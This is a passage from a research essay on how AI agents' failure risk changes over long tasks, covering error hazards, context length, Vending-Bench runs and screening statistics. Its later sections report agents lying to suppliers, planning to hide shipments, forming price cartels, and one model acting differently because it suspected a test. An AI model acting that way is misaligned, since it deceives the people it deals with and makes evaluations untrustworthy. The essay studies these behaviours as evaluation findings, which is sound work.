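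A later paper, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), seems to disagree. It finds that reasoning models, though much more accurate overall, also do worse after earlier mistakes. But it compares answers that happened to contain more or fewer errors, which again mixes easy and hard tasks. Harder problems produce more errors both early and late, even if the early errors don't cause the later ones. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting errors deliberately, so their result is better evidence about cause, at least for the models they tested.

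The hazard can also rise while a run is still free of errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the chance of error when all earlier steps were correct, and in its model this chance rises linearly by about 0.1 percentage points per step over a range of up to 60 steps. This is the sum of a constant hazard and a Weibull hazard with k = 2.

Later steps may also be harder for the model. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning on a 400-step ledger. At each step the model numbered a new record, added two integers, and flagged the record if its code had appeared before. Across 20 runs, the error hazard for flagging repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% after that. The hazard for addition stayed fairly level, and the model never misnumbered a record in 8,000 steps.

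The error rate rose because the work changed. Repeats from 150 or 300 steps back can only occur late in a run, and the model missed many of them. It also flagged new codes as old ones once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second, when there were many more old codes to confuse them with. For repeats from five or 40 steps back, the model missed seven of 120 before step 200 and four of 100 after it, so its recognition at those distances didn't get worse. An agent on a long project is in a similar position, because its later decisions depend on more of what came before.

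### Risk set by the total length

Other mechanisms depend on the length of the whole task and can affect its first steps. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) base their model on attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In long repetitive tasks, only a few tokens matter at each step, but the language model also gives a little weight to many irrelevant ones. They assume that the resulting small errors add up over the context and produce a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold.

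Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the output can go wrong. For q = 2 and a task of length c, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this, for r = 0.0005, with a constant error rate per step that gives the same accuracy at length 40.

| Task length | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 84% |
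| 40 | 71% | 71% |
| 80 | 27% | 51% |
| 160 | 8% | 26% |

Accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops sharply. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using eight kinds of task, including long addition, the Tower of Hanoi and the arithmetic chains that Zhao later adapted. The formula fitted well in almost every case, while a constant rate of independent errors did not. It failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed a method, the formula fitted again.

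In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found that accuracy on repetitive tasks falls faster with task length than a constant error rate would predict. They rejected the hypothesis that errors are independent for every model and task they tried.

Both studies score only complete answers, so they can't show whether the risk rises during a run or is higher from the start in longer tasks. The proposed mechanism suggests that at least part of the added risk is there from the start, because a long input gives the model more irrelevant tokens to attend to at every step. That would fit Zhao's finding about longer lists. It would also fit the result of a remedy that Raju and Netrapalli tried on multiplication. When prompted to label each digit with its position, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary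 prompt.

Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can easily find the information it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy still fell when they replaced the filler with blank space. Even when they blocked the model's attention to the filler altogether, Llama's accuracy on grade-school math was 19.6 points lower than with no filler.

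These are old models, and the larger ones in the study lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost seven points on the math problems and none on a simple adding task. Du and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by having the model copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the math score of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5% to 66.7%.

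Context length can raise the hazard from the first step or only later, depending on where the text comes from. A long specification is there from the beginning, while test output and the agent's own notes build up as it works. Sensitivity to long context can therefore make long tasks more error-prone at the start and any task more error-prone toward its end.

A model may also put less effort into each part of a longer assignment. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models, including Claude Opus 5, make substantially more errors when one prompt contains several tasks that they solve reliably one at a time. They write less reasoning per task, as if a fixed amount had to cover the whole prompt, and the reduction is about the same for every task, including the first. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados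 (2026) found that performance declined slightly with roughly 20 to 100 items in a prompt and collapsed beyond that. The number of items mattered more than the length of the text.

A smaller budget per step doesn't obviously explain the worse performance on Zhao's chains, because Qwen3-8B wrote more per step in the longer task (195 tokens, up from 144). It may play a role when the steps are unrelated. In Zhao's lists of separate sums, where no step used the previous result, the model wrote slightly less per sum when the list was longer, and the share of runs with the first 24 sums right fell by 3.6 percentage points.

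### Noticing and repairing errors

An agent that catches its own mistakes has a lower hazard, but not necessarily a falling one. If an agent makes a serious error in 2% of hours and repairs half of those errors, its hazard is 1% per hour throughout the task. Repair makes the hazard fall only if the agent gets better at it as the task goes on, for example by building a set of tests that expose new bugs.

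Reasoning models can recover from some errors. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave models a wrong first step, presented as their own. Accuracy typically fell by 3.7 to 11.4%, and the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered a model's correct reasoning at fixed points and let it continue from there. Both stylistic changes and factual errors could impair recovery. Such experiments could show whether models get better or worse at recovering as they progress if they compared early and late errors of the same difficulty.

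More reasoning doesn't always help a model notice that something is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into agents' tools and compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same family. In all three families, the reasoning models noticed the faults less often, by 4 to 17 percentage points, though the smallest difference could be due to chance. They changed their next action more often but recovered no better.

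Some errors persist without help. When Serval added 10 to the record count in one of Qwen3-8B's past answers, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the true count before every later message, it returned to the true count within two steps in all 20. A single reminder was less reliable in another test, where Serval inserted irrelevant text before every message and gave the correct count only once, just after the model first lost count. Of the 15 runs that lost count, five never recovered, four recovered for good, and most of the other six later went wrong again. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and agents in real use usually have no such program.

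*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to locate 3,197 errors in failed attempts at reasoning problems and propose a minimal correction for each. Most were slips on steps that the model attempting the problem could usually do when asked about them separately, so the difficulty lay in doing them in the middle of a longer solution. Correcting one error and letting the model continue raised the success rate by only 3.8 percentage points on average. On the harder problems, the model often ran into another obstacle later.

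## When do agents fail in long runs with tools and conversations?

In Zhao's arithmetic chains, one wrong number made the run fail. An agent that works with tools often gets another chance, because it can rerun a failed test, reorder a missing delivery or move on to the next customer. Records of such work can show how the risk of failure changes during one job or how often failures happen from month to month, and these two measures can move in opposite directions.

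### One job or a stream of jobs

The hazard belongs to a single job. Its clock starts at zero with each new job, and a run leaves the calculation at its first failure. When somebody repairs a system after each failure and puts it back to work, as the Swedish mine did with its loading vehicle, engineers can also measure the failure rate. This is the expected number of failures per unit of calendar time. If N(t) counts the failures up to date t, then

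failure rate = dE[N(t)]/dt

Suppose an agent does 200 two-hour jobs a month, and after each failure somebody corrects its instructions before it takes the next job.

| Month | Jobs that fail in the first hour | Jobs that fail in the second hour | Failures in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | 104 |
| 2 | 20 of 200 (10%) | 36 of 180 (20%) | 56 |
| 3 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 19 of 190 (10%) | 29 |

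In each month the risk of failure is twice as high in the second hour of a job as in the first, so the hazard rises within a job. Across months, the failure rate falls from 104 a month to 29 because the corrections work. The hazard can also fall within jobs while the failure rate rises across months, if customers send harder jobs each month and most failures come in the first few minutes.

A fleet's failure rate can be constant even when the hazard of each machine is not. Suppose each machine's hazard rises with k = 2 and s = 100 hours, and each repair makes a machine as good as new. Machines then last 89 hours between failures on average, and the fleet eventually settles at about one failure per 89 machine-hours. The rate levels off because the machines come to have many different ages. An operator who restarts agents after each failure could likewise see a steady failure rate while the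 hazard within every run was rising.

### Does success fall faster than a constant hazard predicts?

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model tried every task three times with each of two scaffolds, which gave 23,392 completed runs. Mean success with the simpler scaffold, a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, fell from 76.3% on short tasks (up to five minutes of human time) to 59.8% on medium tasks (up to 30 minutes) and 50.5% on long tasks (up to two hours). It was 52.1% on very long tasks.

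These figures imply that the pooled hazard falls steeply as the time a human would need for the task increases. The cumulative hazard, −ln S, rises from 0.27 for short tasks to 0.65 for very long ones, a factor of 2.4, while human time rises at least 24-fold. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape parameter k below 0.3.

However, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how long these tasks are for an agent. A document-processing task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. A score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

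Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster with task length than it would if every step carried the same independent risk of failure. They measure length in agent steps instead of human time, and they assume that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one. Under a constant hazard per step, the success rate on long tasks should then be the fourth power of the rate on short tasks. In their example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on long ones, but its actual rate was 22.2%.

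The same calculation for all ten models gives a different picture.

| Model | Success on short tasks | Predicted on long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
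| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than the prediction. Even Qwen3 30B isn't a clear exception, because the 95% interval for its success rate on short tasks is about 67% to 84%, and raising those figures to the fourth power gives 20% and 51%.

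Under a constant hazard, a model's success rate on tasks four times as long is the fourth power of its original rate. Applying this to the mean success rate gives 0.763^4, or 34%, far below the observed 50.5%. Applying it to each of the ten models and then averaging gives 45.6%, because the fourth power barely lowers a strong model's rate but brings a weak model's close to zero. For example, if one model scores 100% and another 50%, their mean is 75%, and 0.75^4 is 32%. But the constant hazard predicts scores of 100% and 6% on the longer tasks, which average 53%. So about 12 of the 17 points by which the observed mean exceeds 34% come from averaging over unequal models. The other five come from models doing better than a constant hazard predicts.

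The results support the claim better on medium tasks, which Khanal and colleagues treat as twice as long as short ones. Six of the ten models had success rates below the square of their short-task rate, and the mean was 59.8%, compared with a predicted 62.1%. Success therefore drops slightly faster than geometrically over the first doubling in length and more slowly over the second. The pooled hazard per step looks roughly constant or gently falling. As with METR's tasks, mixing easy and hard tasks could hide a rising hazard within each.

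Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed faster-than-geometric fall in success to positive correlation between errors, since an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. But positive correlation has the opposite effect, because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs with none. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when the failures are independent and 90% of the time when the steps always fail together. A hazard that rises while the run is still free of errors would make success fall faster than geometrically.

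Their advice to split long tasks into short ones contains a similar mistake. They put the gain for DeepSeek V3 at 13.1 points, the difference between its success rates on short tasks (92.9%) and very long ones (79.8%), but a split task succeeds only if every piece does. Four independent pieces at 92.9% each would all succeed 74.5% of the time, which is worse than attempting the very long task in one go.

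### Failures before the first subtask

Longer tasks produced more runs that ended before completing even the first subtask. The share of such runs rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. GLM-4.5 Air failed 33% of very long tasks and DeepSeek V3 failed 20%, so these runs made up about three quarters of GLM-4.5 Air's failures on very long tasks and half of DeepSeek V3's.

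That looks like infant mortality, but the number of completed subtasks is a crude measure of how long an agent ran before failing. Khanal and colleagues divided every task into three to six subtasks whatever its length, so the first subtask usually takes much more work in a two-hour job than in a five-minute one. An agent can also spend its whole run stuck on the first subtask. The opening steps themselves may be riskier in a longer task, as they were in Zhao's chains, but Khanal's tasks don't share their opening steps, so the results can't show whether that happened.

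The study also tries to detect when a run breaks down. Its software flags a "meltdown" when an agent's last five tool calls become unusually varied. At Khanal and colleagues' threshold, five calls qualify only if they include at least four different tools. An agent that kept repeating one call would never trigger the flag, but one that searched, read, wrote and tested in quick succession could.

DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models, were flagged most often on very long tasks, in 19% and 13% of runs. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to ambitious strategies that spiral out of control, but the detector could also flag ordinary competent work. They have not yet compared the flags with hand-labeled runs, so the flags are weak evidence of when agents fail.

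### Twenty chances to give in

A conversation experiment gives a clearer record of when agents fail. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent says whether it will wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating early counts as failure and ends the run with a reward of one, while waiting to the end earns two.

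This setup avoids two problems with METR's data. The logs show the step at which each run failed, and the agent faces the same choice at every step of every run, so later steps aren't inherently harder. Bogdanov and colleagues collected 84,540 runs from eight models.

The survival curve drops sharply and then levels off. At the first step, 6.2% of agents ate the marshmallow, and by the end 17.6% had. The average hazard over the remaining 19 steps was therefore about 0.7% per step, a ninth of the first-step hazard.

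Individual models followed different curves. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly flat hazard. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the risk was concentrated in the first two or three steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early spike and a second rise in the last six steps, forming a bathtub curve. These groupings are loose, since Bogdanov and colleagues put Qwen3-235B with the flat models in one part of the paper and with the early-spike models in another.

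Most of the early spike came from the prompts. Bogdanov and colleagues told some agents that they were children or seniors, and some that they craved marshmallows. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for agents playing children as for those playing adults, and 5.6 times as high for agents playing seniors. Without the personas, the spike flattened and almost every agent waited until the end.

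The early failures thus resemble those of a batch with some bad joints, because a few combinations of model and prompt fail quickly. These runs also may not count as failures, since an agent told to be a child who craves marshmallows may be playing its part well.

Mixing prompts can only pull the pooled hazard down, so it can't explain the late rise. The hazard must be rising under at least some of the prompts. This is evidence that the hazard grows with progress, at least in Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small.

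The reasons agents gave before eating also changed. In the first six steps, 43% cited impulse or craving. In the last six, only 16% did, while 42% weighed costs and benefits and 20% mentioned fatigue or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing the way people write about waiting, rather than wearing out. Making agents question themselves before deciding raised the odds of eating by about 10%.

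The experiment has no open-ended tool use, and its eight models are well behind those of late 2026. It shows that a language model's behavior over a conversation can have a bathtub-shaped hazard, but not how often this happens with agents doing useful work.

### A year with a vending machine

The longest runs in this area come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In the original test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent started with $500 and managed a simulated vending machine. It had to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

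The 2025 scores are out of date, but how the runs failed is still informative. On average, every model stopped selling before the end of its run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, kept selling until day 102, 82% of the way through, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped on day 8.

Failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave the delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. When this failed, it turned to unrelated actions instead of checking again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

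Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email and began selling again. The hazard up to the first breakdown leaves out what happens afterward in such a run, so an operator would also want to know how often breakdowns occur and how long they last.

These runs suggest a high early hazard, which differences between tasks can't explain because every run had the same task. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without a sale, while the fifth did well. Each agent has to get through its first delivery, and one that does has a working example for later ones, so the hazard within a run could really fall after that point. But there were only five runs per model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record shows that sales could also stop after months of trading.

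### Did the runs fail when memory filled up?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that the growing input in an agent's context window can't be the only explanation for its failure. Agents in the original test saw only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, although they could also save notes. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day a model's memory filled and the average day its sales stopped was only 0.167.

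The correlation is low because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, before its memory filled on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even the higher correlation isn't good evidence that full memory causes failure, because a model that does little each day takes more days both to fill its memory and to fail.

For seven of the nine models, sales stopped an average of two to 51 days after memory had filled, so the collapse didn't coincide with memory filling up. By then, the text given to the model had stopped growing. But a full memory drops its oldest messages, so forgetting could still have contributed to a failure weeks later. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse than agents with smaller ones.

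### The 2026 results

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores only the final bank balance. It also makes the simulation harder, since suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. But agents get better tools for notes and reminders.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra remained first with $15,515.

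According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign that their performance declines. That fits a low, flat hazard of collapse, with no wear-out within the year. The evidence is limited because a model that collapsed would not be among the best, and the published balances are averages that don't show when individual runs went wrong. Each of the three new models also ran alone only six times. A model with a 39% chance of collapsing in each year-long run would still get through all six without collapsing about 5% of the time.

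An agent can end a long run with a poor balance without collapsing. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. The model suspected all year that it was taking a test, and it recalled details of the benchmark from the published paper. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

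This is steady underperformance, with no moment of failure that a hazard rate could describe. It also casts doubt on whether the test predicts how an agent would do in a real shop, since the model might order and bargain differently if it believed the money was real.

### Bad behavior in successful runs

An agent can also complete its task while behaving badly. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September lied to suppliers. It counted a false price as a lie only if the model had the true price in its context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the price up.

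On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas, when it had just paid $1.35. The new supplier matched the false price. On day 200 of another run, Claude took prices it had paid, cut them by about a fifth and presented them as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 misquoted a competitor on day 303.

These examples show that an agent can lie early or late in a run that makes money, but because they were selected, they can't show whether lying becomes more or less common as a run goes on. An evaluator who records only the final balance would count such a run as a success, and the lies may have raised that balance.

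Misconduct therefore needs a separate count from task failure. The time to the first lie has its own hazard, but the run continues afterward and the agent may lie again, so the number of lies per month also matters. One decision can also become a standing policy for the rest of the run, as when Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers.

A model's earnings do not predict its conduct. In a version of the test where agents compete at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone.

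## What can early screening of agents achieve under each hazard shape?

Burn-in cannot improve a batch of identical units. Copies of one AI model are nearly identical because they share the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training. If an operator starts 1,000 copies on a task, stops the ones that go wrong in the first hour and gives the rest new work, the remaining copies will do it no better than the stopped ones would have.

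Screening can still help when agents differ in something other than their weights. The shape of the hazard then determines how well a good start predicts performance in later hours.

### What varies between agents

*To Burn-In, or Not to Burn-In* (Suhir, 2019) proposes using the initial slope of the bathtub curve to judge whether burn-in is worthwhile, and shows that this slope is in effect the variance of the components' failure rates. For agents, several things can vary.

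| Unit | What a short trial removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Versions that do badly on short tasks | Weaknesses that appear only in long runs or that all the candidates share |
| Tool set-up and prompt | Missing permissions, broken tools, instructions that mislead the agent at once | Faults in tools that the trial didn't use, and the model's own weaknesses |
| Task assignment | Tasks that soon defeat the agent | Tasks whose difficult part comes late |
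| Individual run | Runs that have visibly gone wrong | Hidden mistakes, and the risk in the remaining hours |

Screening set-ups most closely resembles hardware burn-in. In the marshmallow experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, dropping the runs that failed at the first step would raise the share of runs that last to the end from 82% to 88%. But most of those failures came from the personas in the prompts, so removing the cause works better than screening out the failed runs, as it does with badly soldered joints.

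A trial run can help decide which tasks to assign to an agent, as GPT-5's split record on METR's tasks of about two hours illustrates. If GPT-5 always passes a third of these tasks, always fails a third and passes each of the rest half the time, its overall success rate is 50%. But its chance of passing a task that it has already passed once is (⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ¼)/½, or 83%. A trial run is therefore a useful screen for recurring work, such as a monthly report, as long as next month's report resembles this month's, though somebody still has to do the tasks that the agent failed.

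Runs of the same model on the same task differ, partly because model output is somewhat random. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs with the vending machine failed within days. A check in the first week would have caught those failures but missed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which came after months of trading.

### How much a screen helps

To last b + t hours, a run must first last b hours and then t more. S(b + t) is therefore S(b) times the chance of lasting the further t hours, and that chance is

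S(b + t)/S(b) = exp(−[H(b + t) − H(b)])

Only the hazard still to come matters. On a Weibull curve, H(t) is ln 2 × (t/T50)^k, which gives

S(b + t)/S(b) = exp(−ln 2 × [((b + t)/T50)^k − (b/T50)^k])

Suppose T50 is ten hours and a run has survived its first hour. For k = 0.6, the term in square brackets is 1.1^0.6 − 0.1^0.6, or 0.81, and the chance of surviving ten more hours is 57%. The table gives this chance for screens of different lengths and, in brackets, the share of runs that pass each screen.

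| Length of screen | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 57% (84%) | 50% (93%) | 44% (99%) |
| 5 hours | 65% (63%) | 50% (71%) | 25% (84%) |
| 10 hours | 70% (50%) | 50% (50%) | 12.5% (50%) |

A run that passes the screen is therefore a better bet than a new one only if the hazard falls.

These figures apply when the same run continues after the screen. If a set-up passes a one-hour trial and then starts a new job, its elapsed time resets to zero. The trial therefore does no lasting harm if the hazard rises within each run, whereas burn-in can wear out hardware. It also brings no lasting benefit if the hazard falls within each run, so any improvement must come from rejecting worse set-ups.

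Screening can raise the average success rate even if every set-up has a constant hazard. Suppose 80 of 100 set-ups have a hazard of 0.05 per hour, and the other 20, which have an unreliable search tool, have a hazard of 0.5 per hour. Without screening, the average success rate on a ten-hour job is 49%. About 62 of the sound set-ups and fewer than two of the flawed ones survive a five-hour trial, and the survivors complete 59% of new ten-hour jobs. A longer trial could raise this to at most 61%, the success rate of a sound set-up.

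The trial rejects about 18 sound set-ups along with 18 flawed ones. A chip that fails burn-in is scrap, but an agent's set-up works as well after a failed trial as it did before, so the operator can test it again or look for the fault.

Whether burn-in pays depends on costs as well as on the mix. Block and Savits (1997), in *Burn-In*, survey the criteria for choosing the best burn-in time, with an emphasis on mixtures of units. In the example, getting one set-up through the trial takes an average of 1.6 attempts and at most 7.8 hours of agent time, and it prevents about ten failures per 100 jobs. If a failed job costs only its ten hours of agent time, the set-up must do eight jobs before the trial pays for itself. If a failure costs as much as 1,000 hours of agent time, the trial pays for itself on the first job. (This flatters the trial a little, since an operator would eventually notice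 a flawed set-up in use.)

Block and Savits also discuss whether to burn in components or whole systems. Testing the search tool on its own would be cheaper than a five-hour trial of the agent and would probably find the flaw in this example, but it would miss mistakes in how the model uses the tool.

### Defects that every copy shares

Screening set-ups, tasks and runs doesn't remove the model's own weaknesses. In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software has its faults from the beginning and keeps them throughout its life. Similarly, every copy of a model shares any weakness in its weights, so discarding the copies that happened to run into it leaves it in all the others.

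Programmers repair common faults, which improves every copy of the program at once. The varied population here is the faults, some of which cause failures much more often than others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so each repair brings a smaller gain than the one before. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.26% after the third, but three more repairs lowered it only to 0.08%. The rarest faults may never appear in testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

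Repairing an agent might mean giving it new instructions, a different tool or further training. Each change makes a new system, so the old test record no longer fully applies. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, note that 10,000 hours without a failure are much better evidence of reliability than 10,000 hours with ten failures followed by repairs. The repaired program probably has further faults, and a bad repair can add one.

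Having a second model check the first helps less if the two tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others for every version. The same variation in difficulty makes an agent's repeated runs agree. Even so, different versions are useful. Daniels and Tudor quote an estimate from the same experiment that a majority vote among three versions made failures five to nine times rarer.

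### What short tests show about long runs

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 one-hour runs without a failure. If each run had a chance p of failing, the chance of no failures would be (1 − p)^1000, which is below 5% for any p above 0.3%. So 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure in a one-hour run. By the same reasoning, the safety standard IEC 61508 requires about 3,000 failure-free trials to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

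Few agents could complete all 1,000 runs without a failure on ordinary work. An agent with a T50 of ten hours and a constant hazard would fail about 67 of them. A perfect record is more plausible on very easy jobs, or if the tester counts only one serious kind of failure, such as deleting a customer's data.

To carry the bound from one hour to 100, the tester has to multiply the cumulative hazard by 100^k.

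| | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in cumulative hazard | 16-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 95% upper bound on failure within 100 hours | 5% | 26% | Near certainty |
| Estimated chance of failure, starting from no prior opinion | 1.6% | 9% | 91% |
| Failure-free one-hour runs needed for a bound of 5% | 926 | 5,841 | About 584,000 |

The bound for k = 2 means that 1,000 perfect one-hour runs can't rule out an agent that is almost sure to fail within 100 hours. The agent tested won't necessarily fail.

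The estimates in the third row extend a formula from Littlewood and Strigini. They consider a program with a constant but unknown hazard, and an observer with no prior opinion about what that hazard is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that the program will last another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

This gives even odds of lasting another t₀ hours. It is also METR's log-logistic curve with β = 1 and T50 = t₀, for the same mathematical reason as before. An observer who doesn't know the hazard has to average over the possible values, just as a pooled curve averages over easy and hard tasks. (For the other two columns, each run's length counts as hours to the power k.)

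The formula shows why testing alone can't support claims of extreme reliability. An observer must see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of another billion without one. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years to produce one expected failure.

At the more modest reliability that most agents need, the length of the test runs can matter more than their number. If an agent completes 59 runs of 100 hours each without a failure, the upper bound on its probability of failing within 100 hours is 5%, whatever the shape of the hazard. Those runs take 5,900 hours in total, about the same as one-hour runs would at k = 1. If k is 0.6, one-hour runs take less than a sixth of that time, but if k is 2 they take about 100 times as long. An operator who doesn't know k should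 therefore prefer full-length tests.

Daniels and Tudor object to statistical testing on similar grounds. They argue that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no confidence that it will run for two hours. This is correct unless there is good reason to think the hazard is constant. Under a constant hazard, a million copies run for an hour each accumulate the same total hazard as one copy run for a million hours.

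A tester can also examine the later hours directly. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate changes during a mission, the tester has to estimate it separately at each point and start the system in a random state typical of that point. With agents, the tester can save the files and conversation from runs that have reached hour 99, then start many copies from there and watch them for an hour. At k = 2, the 100th hour carries 199 times the hazard of the first, so the tester would learn much more from these tests than from the same number of new one-hour runs. The saved states need to vary, though, because 1,000 copies of one state show only how agents perform from that state.

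Lengthening the runs gradually also reduces the dependence on k. Moving from one-hour to two-hour runs multiplies the cumulative hazard by about 1.5 if k = 0.6 and by 4 if k = 2, so a wrong guess about k matters much less than it would in a jump to 100 hours. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar idea for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of failure-free driving over a limited period ahead.

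### When a short screen picks the wrong version

Short tests can mislead an operator choosing between model versions. Suppose version A has a T50 of 20 hours and k = 0.6, and version B has a T50 of 10 hours and k = 2. On one-hour tasks, A succeeds 89% of the time and B 99%, so B looks better on a short screen. On 20-hour tasks, however, A succeeds 50% of the time and B only 6%. Such reversals may be uncommon, since Barry found that a curve with the same slope for every model predicted METR's results best.

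*How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) argues that benchmarks cover only the flat top of a curve that later collapses. It advises operators to measure reliability per step on their own tasks and to plan for a lower success rate than a constant hazard would predict. This advice is sensible if the hazard rises, but the paper's projections support it only weakly. They give a success rate of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100, supposedly from a constant reliability of 61% per step. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and under a constant hazard, a success rate of 42% at eight steps would fall to almost zero by 100. Averaging over systems with very different reliability could produce such figures.

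### The first hour of a longer job

Even if the tester knows k, extrapolating from short tasks also requires the prefix assumption, which here means that the first hour of a 100-hour job is as safe as a one-hour job. In Zhao's pilot, failures on the opening steps roughly doubled when the task was twice as long. If the first hour of a 100-hour job had twice the cumulative hazard of a one-hour job, and the hazard kept the same shape after that, the upper bounds in the table would rise from 5% to 9% for k = 0.6 and from 26% to 45% for k = 1.

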